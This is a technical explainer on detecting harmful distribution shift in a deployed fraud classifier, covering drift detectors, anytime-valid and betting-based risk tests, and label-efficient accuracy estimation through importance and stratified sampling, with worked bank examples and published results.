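When a customer disputes a payment, or the time for disputing it runs out, the bank learns whether the classifier was right. It can record each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and track the average. This average rises under any drift that makes the classifier wrong more often, including the change in fraudsters' tactics that raised the true error rate to 11% while the reweighted estimate stayed at 6%. However, a few extra mistakes in one week may be due to chance, and the bank loses money while it waits to find out.

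Frauds get labeled sooner than honest payments, so nearly all the early labels are for frauds. The bank should therefore wait until every payment from a given day has its label before adding that day to the average, or pay investigators to label a random sample sooner. The delays described below add to that wait.

### Early stream detectors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a rule that became a standard baseline, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After i examples, let p_i be the share that the model got wrong. Its standard deviation is

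s_i = √(p_i · (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 · s_min, and an alarm when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3 · s_min. After an alarm, the operator trains a new model on only the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm.

Suppose the bank's lowest error rate was 3.6%, over its first 2,000 payments. Then s_min is √(0.036 × 0.964 / 2,000), or about 0.42 percentage points. The warning line is at 4.43% and the alarm line at 4.85%. If the error rate then jumps to 6%, p_i rises slowly because it still includes the first 2,000 payments, and p_i + s_i typically reaches the alarm line after about 1,160 more. If the same jump came after 20,000 payments, reaching the alarm line would take about 2,500 more payments.

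Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data streams with known changes. On one of them, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. A perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier, gained little, and on three streams it did slightly worse with DDM than without. The researchers also tested DDM on electricity prices in New South Wales, using a decision tree to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. On the final day, the tree's error rate was 10.4% when trained on the data DDM selected, 18.7% when trained on all the data and 12.5% when trained on the last year. But a day has only 48 half-hour periods, so these are 5, 9 and 6 mistakes. The final week is better evidence, and its error rates were 19.9% with DDM, 23.5% with all the data and 24.7% with the last year.

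There was less evidence on false alarms. DDM raised none on a set of census records that should not have contained drift, but that is only one data set. The rule can also fail for accurate models if applied literally. A model with a 3.6% error rate has a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on the first 30 payments, which would make p_min, s_min and therefore the alarm line zero.

ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, avoids averaging over the model's whole life. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the two parts have clearly different error rates, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. For n_0 older and n_1 newer results, with n = n_0 + n_1, the simplest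 version requires a difference larger than

√(½ · (1/n_0 + 1/n_1) · ln(4n / δ))

where δ is the false alarm rate that the operator accepts. Dividing δ by n makes up for the many possible splits. With 2,000 payments in each part and δ = 5%, the difference has to exceed 8 percentage points. A refined version uses the variance of the results and needs a little over 4 points. A rise from 3.6% to 6% would go unnoticed in either case until more labels arrived.

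ADWIN compares the recent error rate with the earlier one, so its alarms do not depend on whether the error rate is acceptable. It can also respond when the error rate falls. If the error rate rises and ADWIN drops the older results, the higher rate becomes the new baseline. This is reasonable for an operator who uses ADWIN to trigger retraining, but a bank that has promised its regulator an error rate below 5% needs a fixed limit.

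### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the bank runs it once, on a sample whose size it chose in advance. But monitoring repeats the test. If the bank tests each day's payments separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Testing all the payments so far, instead of only the latest day's, reduces the problem because successive tests share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide. It does not remove the problem. Ten evenly spaced tests on a growing sample still raise the false alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test to about 19%, and with unlimited tests a false alarm becomes certain. This happens because the average fluctuates around its true value, and the bank stops the first time it is far enough away to trigger an alarm.

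In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated coin flips that came up heads 60% of the time. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on that rate, designed to be too high in 10% of samples. When they calculated it once per sample, it was too high about 10% of the time, as intended. When they recalculated it as the flips came in, up to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been too high at some point soon passed 10%.

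One remedy is to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the checks, as Bonferroni corrections do. The bank does not know how many checks it will make, so it needs an endless series of shares that add up to no more than 5%. It could give half of the 5% to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on, but the thirtieth would then have to meet a significance level of about 0.000000005%. If the shares instead shrink with the square of the check's number, the thirtieth gets about 0.003%. Both corrections ignore what the checks have in common, so they require more evidence than necessary. In the coin simulations, the halving scheme was so strict that the bound did not tighten as more flips came in.

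### A limit that allows continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use an anytime-valid lower bound, which has a 95% probability of being below the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously. An ordinary 95% lower bound has that probability only at a single chosen sample size. The bank can therefore check the anytime-valid bound after every payment and stop whenever it likes.

Their test has three steps:

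1. Measure the model's risk on labelled reference data, and add a margin to get an upper bound on the old risk.
2. As production labels arrive, average the loss since deployment and subtract an anytime-valid margin. The result is a lower bound on the running risk, the model's average risk since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

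If the true running risk never exceeds the old risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. With 95% confidence in each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. To lower that limit to 5%, the bank would use 97.5% confidence for each.

The reference data need only an ordinary bound, because the bank calculates it once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

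√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

for n labels and a confidence of 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 reference labels give a margin of 3.9 percentage points and 10,000 give 1.2. The anytime-valid version costs more. One that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe has a margin of about 5.6 points after 1,000 production labels and 2.3 after 10,000.

These margins determine how small a rise in the error rate the bank can detect. Suppose its reference error rate is 3.6% and its tolerance is one percentage point. With 1,000 reference labels, the alarm line is at 3.6 + 3.9 + 1 = 8.5%, so a rise to 6% would almost certainly never set off an alarm. With 10,000 reference labels, the line is at 5.8%. If the error rate were 11% from the first day, the alarm would then typically go off after about 1,200 new labels, but at 6% it would take more than a million.

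Hoeffding's inequality is this cautious because it allows for the most variable losses possible, such as those of a classifier that is wrong half the time. The losses of a classifier that is wrong 3.6% of the time vary much less. Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these bounds detected harmful changes more often and with fewer labels. In one simulation with 1,000 reference labels, the margin was about 2.5 points.

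The test makes no assumption about the kind of drift, and the production data can keep changing while the test runs. It mainly requires the loss to have a known maximum. For example, the bank could count a missed fraud as ten times worse than a false alert, but it would have to cap losses measured in dollars.

The test is also insensitive to changes that do little damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones. They set the test's tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful enough to cause an alarm, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three strengths of fog to photographs. The model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the test monitored how often the correct label was missing from the set.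 Only the thickest fog consistently caused an alarm.

They compared this with conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that a data stream has stopped behaving like random draws from one distribution. In simulations, the martingales gave similar results for a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. The martingales also missed a harmful change that had happened before monitoring began, because the stream was stable from then on. Comparing the model's current risk with its risk before the change detects the harm in that case.

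### Stretching a few labels with a second model

The bank may have thousands of payments a day but only enough investigators to label a few. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to use the unlabelled inputs too. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the true labels are used to correct its bias.

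At each step, the risk estimate is

true loss on labelled inputs + η · (guessed loss on unlabelled inputs − guessed loss on labelled inputs)

where each loss is an average. "Guessed" means that the second model's answers stand in for the correct ones, and η sets how much weight the guesses get.

Suppose investigators label 1,000 payments and find that the classifier got 6.2% wrong. The classifier disagrees with the second model on 8.5% of these payments and on 8.0% of a much larger unlabelled set. With η = 1, the estimate is 6.2 + (8.0 − 8.5) = 5.7%. The adjustment lowers the estimate because the labelled payments happened to be slightly harder than the rest.

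The false alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is often wrong, as long as the labelled and unlabelled payments are random samples from the same period. The model's mistakes then raise or lower both guessed losses equally on average, so they cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also adjust η using only earlier steps. If the guesses have been only weakly related to the true losses, η falls towards zero and the method relies on the true labels alone.

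A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the lower bound can be closer to it. But the adjusted estimate can fall below 0% or above 100%, and this wider range loosens the bound. The method detects harm sooner only if the reduction in noise tightens the bound more than the wider range loosens it.

The sampling condition is a serious problem for the bank because its labels come from disputes over payments made months ago, while its unlabelled payments are from today. If the second model's mistakes have changed in the meantime, they no longer cancel out. The bank would have to pay for labels on a small random sample of its current payments.

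Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. They set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25%, which is high for a bank. In the first experiment, they added increasing noise to small photographs, and a larger image classifier supplied the guessed labels. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at around step 760, and the labels-only test of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised one at around step 800. A test that used no production labels never raised an alarm. With a different loss function, the deployed model could supply the guessed labels itself. Their method then raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only test at about step 790.

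In the second test, a small language model answered questions on medicine, social situations and other subjects. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues introduced questions that a larger model had failed. The risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at around step 500 with guesses and step 530 without them.

The guesses cut the delay between the crossing and the alarm from 200 steps to 160 on the photographs and from 250 to 220 on the questions. This is useful, but most of the delay remains. Better guesses help more, as the average alarm times for the question-answering task show.

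| Model that supplied the guesses | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with adjusted η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest model and a fixed η, using the guesses was barely better than the labels-only test. With GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and an adjusted η, the delay after the crossing was about a third shorter.

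### The cost of averaging since deployment

The questions became harder at step 200, but the risk did not cross the limit until step 280, probably in large part because the test averages over every step since deployment. The 200 earlier, easier steps kept the average down, which would delay the crossing even without noise.

The effect grows with the model's age. Suppose the bank knew its error rate exactly, and it jumped from 3.6% to 6% after 30 days. The average since deployment would pass a limit of 4.6% after another 21 days. If the jump came after 300 days, the average would take another 214 days to pass the same limit. More labels per day would not shorten these delays, because the true average stays below the limit until then.

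Zhang and colleagues defend the running average by saying they want to detect lasting deterioration. A single bad day barely changes the average, which may suit a bank that would not retrain for that reason. But a model that has worked well for two years could then do badly for months without triggering an alarm.

### Betting against the current error rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their starting hypothesis is that the risk has been at or below a limit ε at every step, and they treat the evidence against it as winnings from a series of bets. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each labelled example, the wealth changes by a factor of

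1 + λ · (z − ε)

where z is the model's loss on that example and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the label. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

With a limit of 5% and λ = 1, each mistake by the classifier multiplies the wealth by 1.95, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. If exactly 5% of answers are wrong, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the bettor can expect no profit. A gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the bank checks.

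If the error rate is 11% from the start, the wealth typically grows by about 2.8% per payment and reaches 20 after about 110 payments. But if the classifier first handles 1,000 payments with an error rate of 3.6%, the wealth shrinks to about a hundred-billionth of its starting value. The bettor has to win all of that back, so the alarm comes about 1,000 payments after the error rate jumps to 11%. More generally, Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows with the time before the change.

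They reduce the problem with a formula that sets the bet λ to zero while the average of past losses is below the limit, so the bettor loses nothing during that time. But when the error rate jumps, betting resumes only once that average has risen above the limit. In the example, this takes about 230 payments after a good run of 1,000 and about 2,300 after a good run of 10,000. Old data can therefore delay detection even when the test is of the current risk.

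A sliding window uses only the most recent results, so the test reacts faster, but a short run of bad luck has more influence and false alarms become more likely. The formal guarantee applies to wealth accumulated since the start, and recalculating that wealth over the last 50 results is more like starting a new test at every step.

Timans and colleagues used windows in three experiments, each with a 10% limit on the monitored risk and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. In the first, photographs of house numbers gradually replaced some of the photographs of everyday objects that a classifier was trained to identify, and the monitored risk was how often an outlier detector confused the two. The second used satellite images from the five years after a model's training data ended, and the third used records of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Raising an alarm whenever the average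 loss passed 10% was quick but caused too many false alarms. Among the methods designed to control false alarms, the betting test had the shortest delays.

They also ran a separate bet for each possible setting of the model's decision threshold. A bank could do the same for the score above which it flags a payment. If some thresholds have not triggered an alarm, switching to one of them may be enough, but if all of them have, the model itself needs attention. The false alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover whichever one the bank picks from those that remain.

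### Choosing between delay and false alarms

Another way to stop a long good run from hiding a new problem, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm will come eventually, so the bank can limit only how often false alarms come, not the chance of ever having one. Gary Lorden published a result in 1971 that shows the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

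Suppose the bank sets δ to one in 100,000, so that it can expect at least 100,000 labelled payments before a false alarm. In the betting example with λ = 1, a fresh test must then reach a wealth of 100,000. It does so about 410 payments after the error rate jumps to 11%, whether the classifier has been in service for a week or for two years.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) takes a related approach to harmful shifts and shows that the expected delay falls as the increase in the model's loss grows. The size of that increase usually affects the delay more than the false alarm rate δ does. The wealth needed for an alarm is 1/δ, but wealth grows exponentially, so cutting δ from 10% to 1% only doubles the delay. Small increases in the error rate take far more labels to detect. With a limit of 5% on the error rate, δ = 5% and the best possible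 bet size, a new test needs about 105 labels to detect an error rate of 11%, 370 to detect 8% and 3,000 to detect 6%. A bank that gets 100 random labels a month would need two and a half years to detect an error rate of 6%.

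## Choosing which inputs to label to measure accuracy

If a bank picks payments at random for its investigators to check, they will spend nearly all their time confirming that the classifier was right. Suppose the classifier has scored 10,000 payments and got 100 of them wrong, and the investigators can check 200. They should expect to find two mistakes, but they have a 13% chance of finding none, which would make the estimated error rate zero.

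If the true error rate is ε, the estimate from n random labels has a variance of ε(1 − ε)/n. For the bank, with ε = 0.01 and n = 200, the standard deviation is 0.70 percentage points, which is large next to a true error rate of 1%. To reduce it to 0.2 points, the bank would need about 2,475 labels, of which about 2,450 would be for correct predictions. The problem is worse for more accurate models. At an error rate of 0.1%, 200 random labels reveal no wrong predictions 82% of the time.

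Prediction-powered monitoring uses a second model's guesses to get more information from a random sample, but the bank can also change which payments it labels, since it usually has some idea of where the mistakes are. Suppose 8,000 predictions are confident and 0.1% of them are wrong, while 2,000 are uncertain and 4.6% of them are wrong. That makes 8 + 92 = 100 mistakes. Labeling more of the uncertain payments would find more mistakes, but the bank would then have to correct its accuracy estimate for oversampling payments where mistakes are common.

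### Weighting an uneven sample

Importance sampling makes this correction. The bank draws n payments independently, picking payment x with probability q(x) each time. Let z(x) be 1 if the classifier got x wrong and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) = 1/10,000 be each payment's share of the batch. The estimated error rate is

ε̂ = (1/n) · Σ z(x) · p(x)/q(x)

where the sum runs over the payments drawn. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is an importance weight, like those that carried old labels over to new data. This time the bank sets q itself, so it knows the weights exactly and does not have to assume anything about the kind of drift.

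The average contribution of one draw, with the sum now over all 10,000 payments, is

Σ q(x) · z(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) · z(x) = ε

The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that gives every payment some chance of selection. The variance of one draw is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since z² = z, this gives

Var(ε̂) = (1/n) · [Σ z(x) · p(x)²/q(x) − ε²]

Only mistakes contribute to the sum, and a mistake contributes a lot if the bank was unlikely to pick it.

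Suppose the bank spends half its labels on the uncertain payments, which make up a fifth of the batch. Each uncertain payment then has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each confident payment has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Uncertain mistakes are 0.92% of all payments and confident mistakes are 0.08%, so the sum is 0.0092 × 0.4 + 0.0008 × 1.6 = 0.00496. Subtracting ε² = 0.0001 and dividing by 200 gives a variance of 0.0000243, which is 49% of the variance under random sampling. The 200 labels therefore estimate accuracy about as precisely as 400 random ones would.

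Giving uncertain payments an even larger share of the labels can undo the gain. If they get 95% of the labels, the weights are 0.21 and 16, and the sum is 0.0092 × 0.21 + 0.0008 × 16 = 0.0147. The variance is then about one and a half times that of random sampling. Most of it comes from the eight confident mistakes, because each one carries a weight of 16 if the bank draws it.

| Share of labels on uncertain payments | Weight of a confident payment | Variance relative to random sampling | The same, if 1% of confident predictions are wrong |
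|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in random sampling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 63% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 92% | 10 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 16 | 1.48 | 7.7 |

The danger of the 95% design is hard to see from its results. In 99 samples out of 100, the sample contains no confident mistake and the estimate is usually within a few tenths of a point of 0.92%. In the remaining sample, a confident mistake adds 16/200, or 8 percentage points, to the estimate. An operator who calculated the estimate's standard deviation from the labels would usually get about 0.3 points, but the true figure is 0.86.

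The last column of the table assumes that thieves switch to purchases that the classifier confidently scores as honest, raising the error rate on confident predictions from 0.1% to 1%. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance rises sharply if the bank has moved too many labels away from the confident payments. Dividing the labels equally still does slightly better than random sampling, so it is a safer choice than the 63% split that was best before the change.

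The variance formula also gives the best q. If the bank knew the mistakes in advance, it would draw only from those. Each would have a weight of 0.01, and a single label would give an estimate of exactly 1%. But the bank has at best a probability of error e(x) for each payment, and the variance is then lowest when q(x) is proportional to √e(x). An uncertain payment in the example is 46 times as likely to be wrong as a confident one, so the bank should be √46, or about 6.8, times as likely to pick it, which produces the 63% split.

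*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) instead samples inputs in proportion to their expected loss, which it describes as the best achievable rule. For an error rate, this rule samples uncertain inputs too heavily. It would put 92% of the labels on uncertain payments, and the estimate would have exactly the same variance as under random sampling. The two rules agree when the input determines the loss, but not when it determines only the probability of a mistake.

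### Stratified importance sampling

Stratified sampling divides the batch into groups, called strata, and fixes how many labels each one gets. The simplest version allocates labels in proportion to each stratum's size. In the example, 160 would go to confident payments and 40 to uncertain ones, which lowers the variance by only 3%. Neyman allocation also accounts for how much the loss varies within each stratum. It would give the uncertain payments about 125 labels and cut the variance by 54%, but to calculate this allocation the bank would need to know the error rates it is trying to measure.

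Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine fixed strata with uneven sampling inside them. They designed the method for a bank-like situation, with rare errors, a fixed budget and labels that arrive in a single batch:

1. Divide the batch into strata, for example by predicted class, model version or ranges of an input feature. Merge very small strata.
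2. Give each stratum a number of labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw inputs with probability proportional to s(x)^α. Here s(x) is a score such as the classifier's uncertainty, and α controls how strongly the draws favour high scores.
4. Label the drawn inputs and calculate a weighted error rate for each stratum, using its own sampling probabilities.
5. Average these error rates, weighting each stratum by its share of the batch.

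To compare this with its two parent methods, write w_j for the share of the batch in stratum j, ε_j for its error rate and V_j for the variance of one weighted draw inside it. Let r_j be the share of draws that the stratum would get under plain importance sampling with the same scores. The variances are

stratified random sampling: (1/n) · Σ w_j · ε_j(1 − ε_j)

stratified importance sampling: (1/n) · Σ w_j · V_j

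plain importance sampling: (1/n) · [Σ (w_j²/r_j) · (V_j + ε_j²) − ε²]

The combined method beats stratified random sampling if the weights reduce the variance within strata on average, even if they increase it in some strata.

Unlike plain importance sampling, the combined method fixes the number of labels in each stratum, so that number no longer varies by chance. But because it allocates labels by size, the bank can't move them to strata with more mistakes. The combined method is better only if the first effect is larger.

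Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's condition for this comparison is wrong because their proof treats the weights inside a stratum as equal to the global weights. For example, if the strata are the confident and uncertain payments, and plain importance sampling takes half its draws from the uncertain ones, the published condition favours the combined method even though that method's variance is almost twice as high.

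The error does not affect their experiments, which compare each method with random sampling on fully labelled data. An efficiency of 2 means that random sampling has twice the mean squared error, so it would need about twice as many labels to match.

| Data | Share of predictions wrong | Labels | Stratified random | Plain importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed industrial system | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
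| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast-cancer diagnosis | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (smaller set, simpler model) | 3.8% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest when mistakes are rare and the score predicts them well. On the breast-cancer data, the score predicted mistakes poorly, so plain importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding stratification removed this loss, and the combined method's efficiency stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 for every budget from 30 to 100 labels. However, the model made only about seven mistakes on the 285 test cases.

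The credit result is less convincing. In theory, efficiency should hardly depend on the number of labels, but it varies between 0.87 and 1.42 across eight sample sizes and averages about 1.1. The 1.42 in the table is probably a lucky result. On the industrial system, which most resembles the bank's problem, the combined method was well ahead with 500 labels. With 2,500 labels, it scored 4.53 and plain importance sampling scored 4.86, a difference well within the margin of error.

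The exponent α mattered more than the strata on MNIST. Raising α from 0.25, the value used in the table, to 0.5 increased the figure for plain importance sampling from 7.84 to 12.56 and for the combined method from 8.97 to 14.36. This fits the square-root rule, since the MNIST score was one minus the classifier's confidence, which is roughly a probability of error. On Digits, a setting with α = 1 and finer strata reached 1.65 for plain importance sampling and 1.13 for the combined method with the same 80 labels. A bank has to choose α before it sees the labels, so it can't count on the best of these figures. The square root (α = 0.5) is a sensible default if the score behaves like a probability of error.

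### Updating the choice as labels arrive

The bank could also label in rounds and use the early labels to decide what to check next. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested two such adaptive designs. On MNIST with α = 0.25, adaptive importance sampling reached an efficiency of 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400, compared with 8.97 and 9.27 for their fixed design. But with α = 0.5, the fixed design was ahead at every budget they tested up to 600 labels, so a better initial choice helped more than updating. On the breast-cancer data, an adaptive form of stratified sampling was ahead with 40 labels and roughly level or behind at other budgets.

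Kossen and colleagues use a second model, the surrogate, to help choose which inputs to label. The surrogate predicts the correct answer for each input, and the operator is more likely to label an input if that prediction implies a high loss for the deployed model. The operator can then retrain the surrogate on the new labels and repeat.

Since nobody wants to pay for the same label twice, each draw comes from the inputs still unlabelled. Ordinary importance weights are wrong for such draws, so Kossen and colleagues use weights from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. With N inputs and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th label is

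v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the operator picked that input from those remaining. If every draw is uniform, every weight is 1. The same is true if the operator ends up labelling everything, however uneven the draws were. With 200 labels out of 10,000, the correction is small. A confident payment drawn first in the equal split gets a weight of 1.59 instead of 1.6.

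Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two simpler sets of photographs, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. As surrogates, they used ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and trained them only once.

Using the deployed model as its own surrogate was less reliable. When Kossen and colleagues trained a standard network on just 250 clothing images, sampling by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. Overconfidence was probably the cause, since an input that the network gets confidently wrong is unlikely to be selected and has a large weight if it is. A random forest, which makes different mistakes from a neural network, was the best surrogate on that task. The researchers also set a minimum selection probability for every input, which caps the weights.

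Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. As the surrogate, they used a small model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. On four text-classification tasks, their method reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a model ten times its size.

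An operator normally runs such a procedure only once, so they can't see how much its estimates vary. Berrada and colleagues estimate the variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from that one run. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most settings with 100 or more labels. But resampling can't reveal a mistake that the sample missed, so it would give false reassurance in 99 out of 100 runs of the 95% design above.

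Wrong labels can also make active testing fail. This happened in one of Berrada and colleagues' tests, on the sentiment of film reviews, where the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target and many reviews were mislabelled. When the model was confident and right, the false label produced a very large loss on an input that was expected to have a low one, and the weight made it larger still. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. Removing the high-loss reviews fixed this, but an operator who deletes every surprising label will also delete the model's real mistakes. The bank would do better to have a second investigator check any label with a large weighted loss.

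Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the weights caused trouble even without this problem. They evaluated models that write out their answers instead of choosing a label, and importance-weighted sampling did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was too often confident about questions that were hard for the target model, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate.

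Liu and colleagues use strata instead. A small model answers each question ten times, and they measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten agree form one stratum, and the rest form four more according to the amount of disagreement. They allocate labels among the strata by an approximate Neyman rule, using the small model's consistency as a proxy for the unknown variation in the target's loss, and draw questions at random within each stratum. A constant in the rule stops any stratum from getting more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding, so one question that the small model misjudged can't dominate the result.

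This caution limits both the risk and the gain. To match the precision of random sampling, the method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on one benchmark and 68 instead of 80 on another. Across all four benchmarks, it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average. The allocation rule contributed about as much to the gain as the strata did. In a test on one benchmark, stratified sampling with labels allocated in proportion to stratum size had 91% of the squared error of random sampling, and the approximate Neyman rule reduced this to 84%. Knowing the true variation within each stratum would have reduced it only to 83%.

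### Why labels bought for training mislead

The bank also buys labels to retrain the classifier, but using them to measure accuracy can overstate the error rate. Choosing training examples to improve a model is called active learning, and many of its selection rules favour uncertain inputs. If half the payments the bank labels come from the uncertain group, about 2.35% of the labelled predictions are wrong. If it labels only uncertain payments, 4.6% are wrong. The true rate is 1%, and collecting more labels in the same way would not bring the measured rate closer to it.

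Farquhar and colleagues showed this bias in a fixed neural network while an active-learning rule chose which images to label. The plain average of the losses was too high because the rule selected the hardest images. Their weights removed the bias without increasing the variance. In the bank's equal split, the expected 4.6 mistakes on uncertain inputs get a weight of 0.4 and count as 1.84, while the expected 0.1 mistakes on confident inputs get a weight of 1.6 and count as 0.16. The weighted total is 2 mistakes in 200 labels, an error rate of 1%.

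Reweighting requires every input to have had some chance of selection. Many active-learning rules take only the highest-scoring inputs, so the others have no chance. If the bank labels only uncertain payments, reweighting can at best give an estimate of 0.92%, which leaves out the confident mistakes. The estimate would stay at 0.92% however many confident mistakes a new kind of fraud added. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness, for example by selecting a random input some of the time and following the rule otherwise. With 10% random picks, though, an input that the rule would never select has a weight of about 10, the same as a confident payment in the 92% design.

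The weights also can't correct for overfitting. A model usually does better on examples it was trained on than on new ones. With suitable weights, this month's labels can fairly measure the current classifier, which wasn't trained on them, but not the new version that the bank trains on them. Overfitting makes the error rate look too low, while selecting hard examples makes it look too high. In some of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the two biases were similar in size, but an operator has no reason to expect them to cancel.

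In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) recommend measuring accuracy on a separate, representative sample with its own share of the label budget. They reviewed 164 studies on wildlife recordings and images, where experts' time limits labeling. The studies almost never counted the labels needed to test the model, because most took their test data from existing benchmarks. If the operator still has to label a test set, a method that halves the training labels reduces the total by much less than half.

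McEwen and colleagues accept that reweighting works in principle but consider it fragile in practice. They point to selection rules with no defined probabilities, to extreme weights, and to batches, in which the choice of one input affects the choice of others. Setting thresholds is also a problem. If a bank set its flagging threshold using mostly uncertain payments, their scores would be distributed quite differently from those of its ordinary traffic.

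The bank can measure accuracy with a moderately uneven sample, such as the equal split, which halves the variance and remains valid as long as the bank keeps those labels out of training. A uniform sample is more flexible, because the bank can use it for any measure of performance and for future versions of the model, regardless of where the old version was uncertain. It is also easier to combine with the continuous tests described earlier, which need a loss with a known maximum. Weights of up to 16 raise that maximum from 1 to 16, which makes the margin from Hoeffding's inequality 16 times as wide.

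The bank should store each payment's selection probability with its label, whichever sampling design it uses. Labelled data often outlasts the model that guided its collection, and without those probabilities nobody can reweight it later.

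## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

Retraining may not pay even when the bank knows that its classifier's error rate has risen. A new version costs money to produce, and it has to prevent enough mistakes to cover that cost before it too goes out of date. The bank therefore needs to know the staleness cost, which is how much worse the old model performs than a fresh one. If fraud has become harder for any model to detect, the error rate rises but the staleness cost may be close to zero.

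### What retraining costs

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn et al., 2025) lists the costs of computing, energy, collecting and cleaning data, and the experts who deploy and maintain the model. It adds that a new model generally brings a higher risk. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin et al., 2022), which describes Amazon's monitoring service, also includes the overhead of gradual deployment, in which the new model replaces the old one in stages.

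Suppose each retraining of a bank's fraud classifier costs $200 for labels, $20 for computing and $180 for staff time to validate and release the new version. A 1% chance that the new version is worse than the old one and loses $10,000 before anyone notices adds $100 on average, for a total of $500. This total should include only costs the bank would avoid by not retraining, so it excludes labels that come from customers' disputes and labels the bank buys anyway to measure accuracy.

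### The best interval under steady decay

In the simplest model, retraining brings the staleness cost down to zero, and the daily loss then grows by g each day. After T days the daily loss is gT, so the average over the interval is gT/2. If each retraining costs c, then

average daily cost = c/T + gT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + g/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

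T = √(2c/g)

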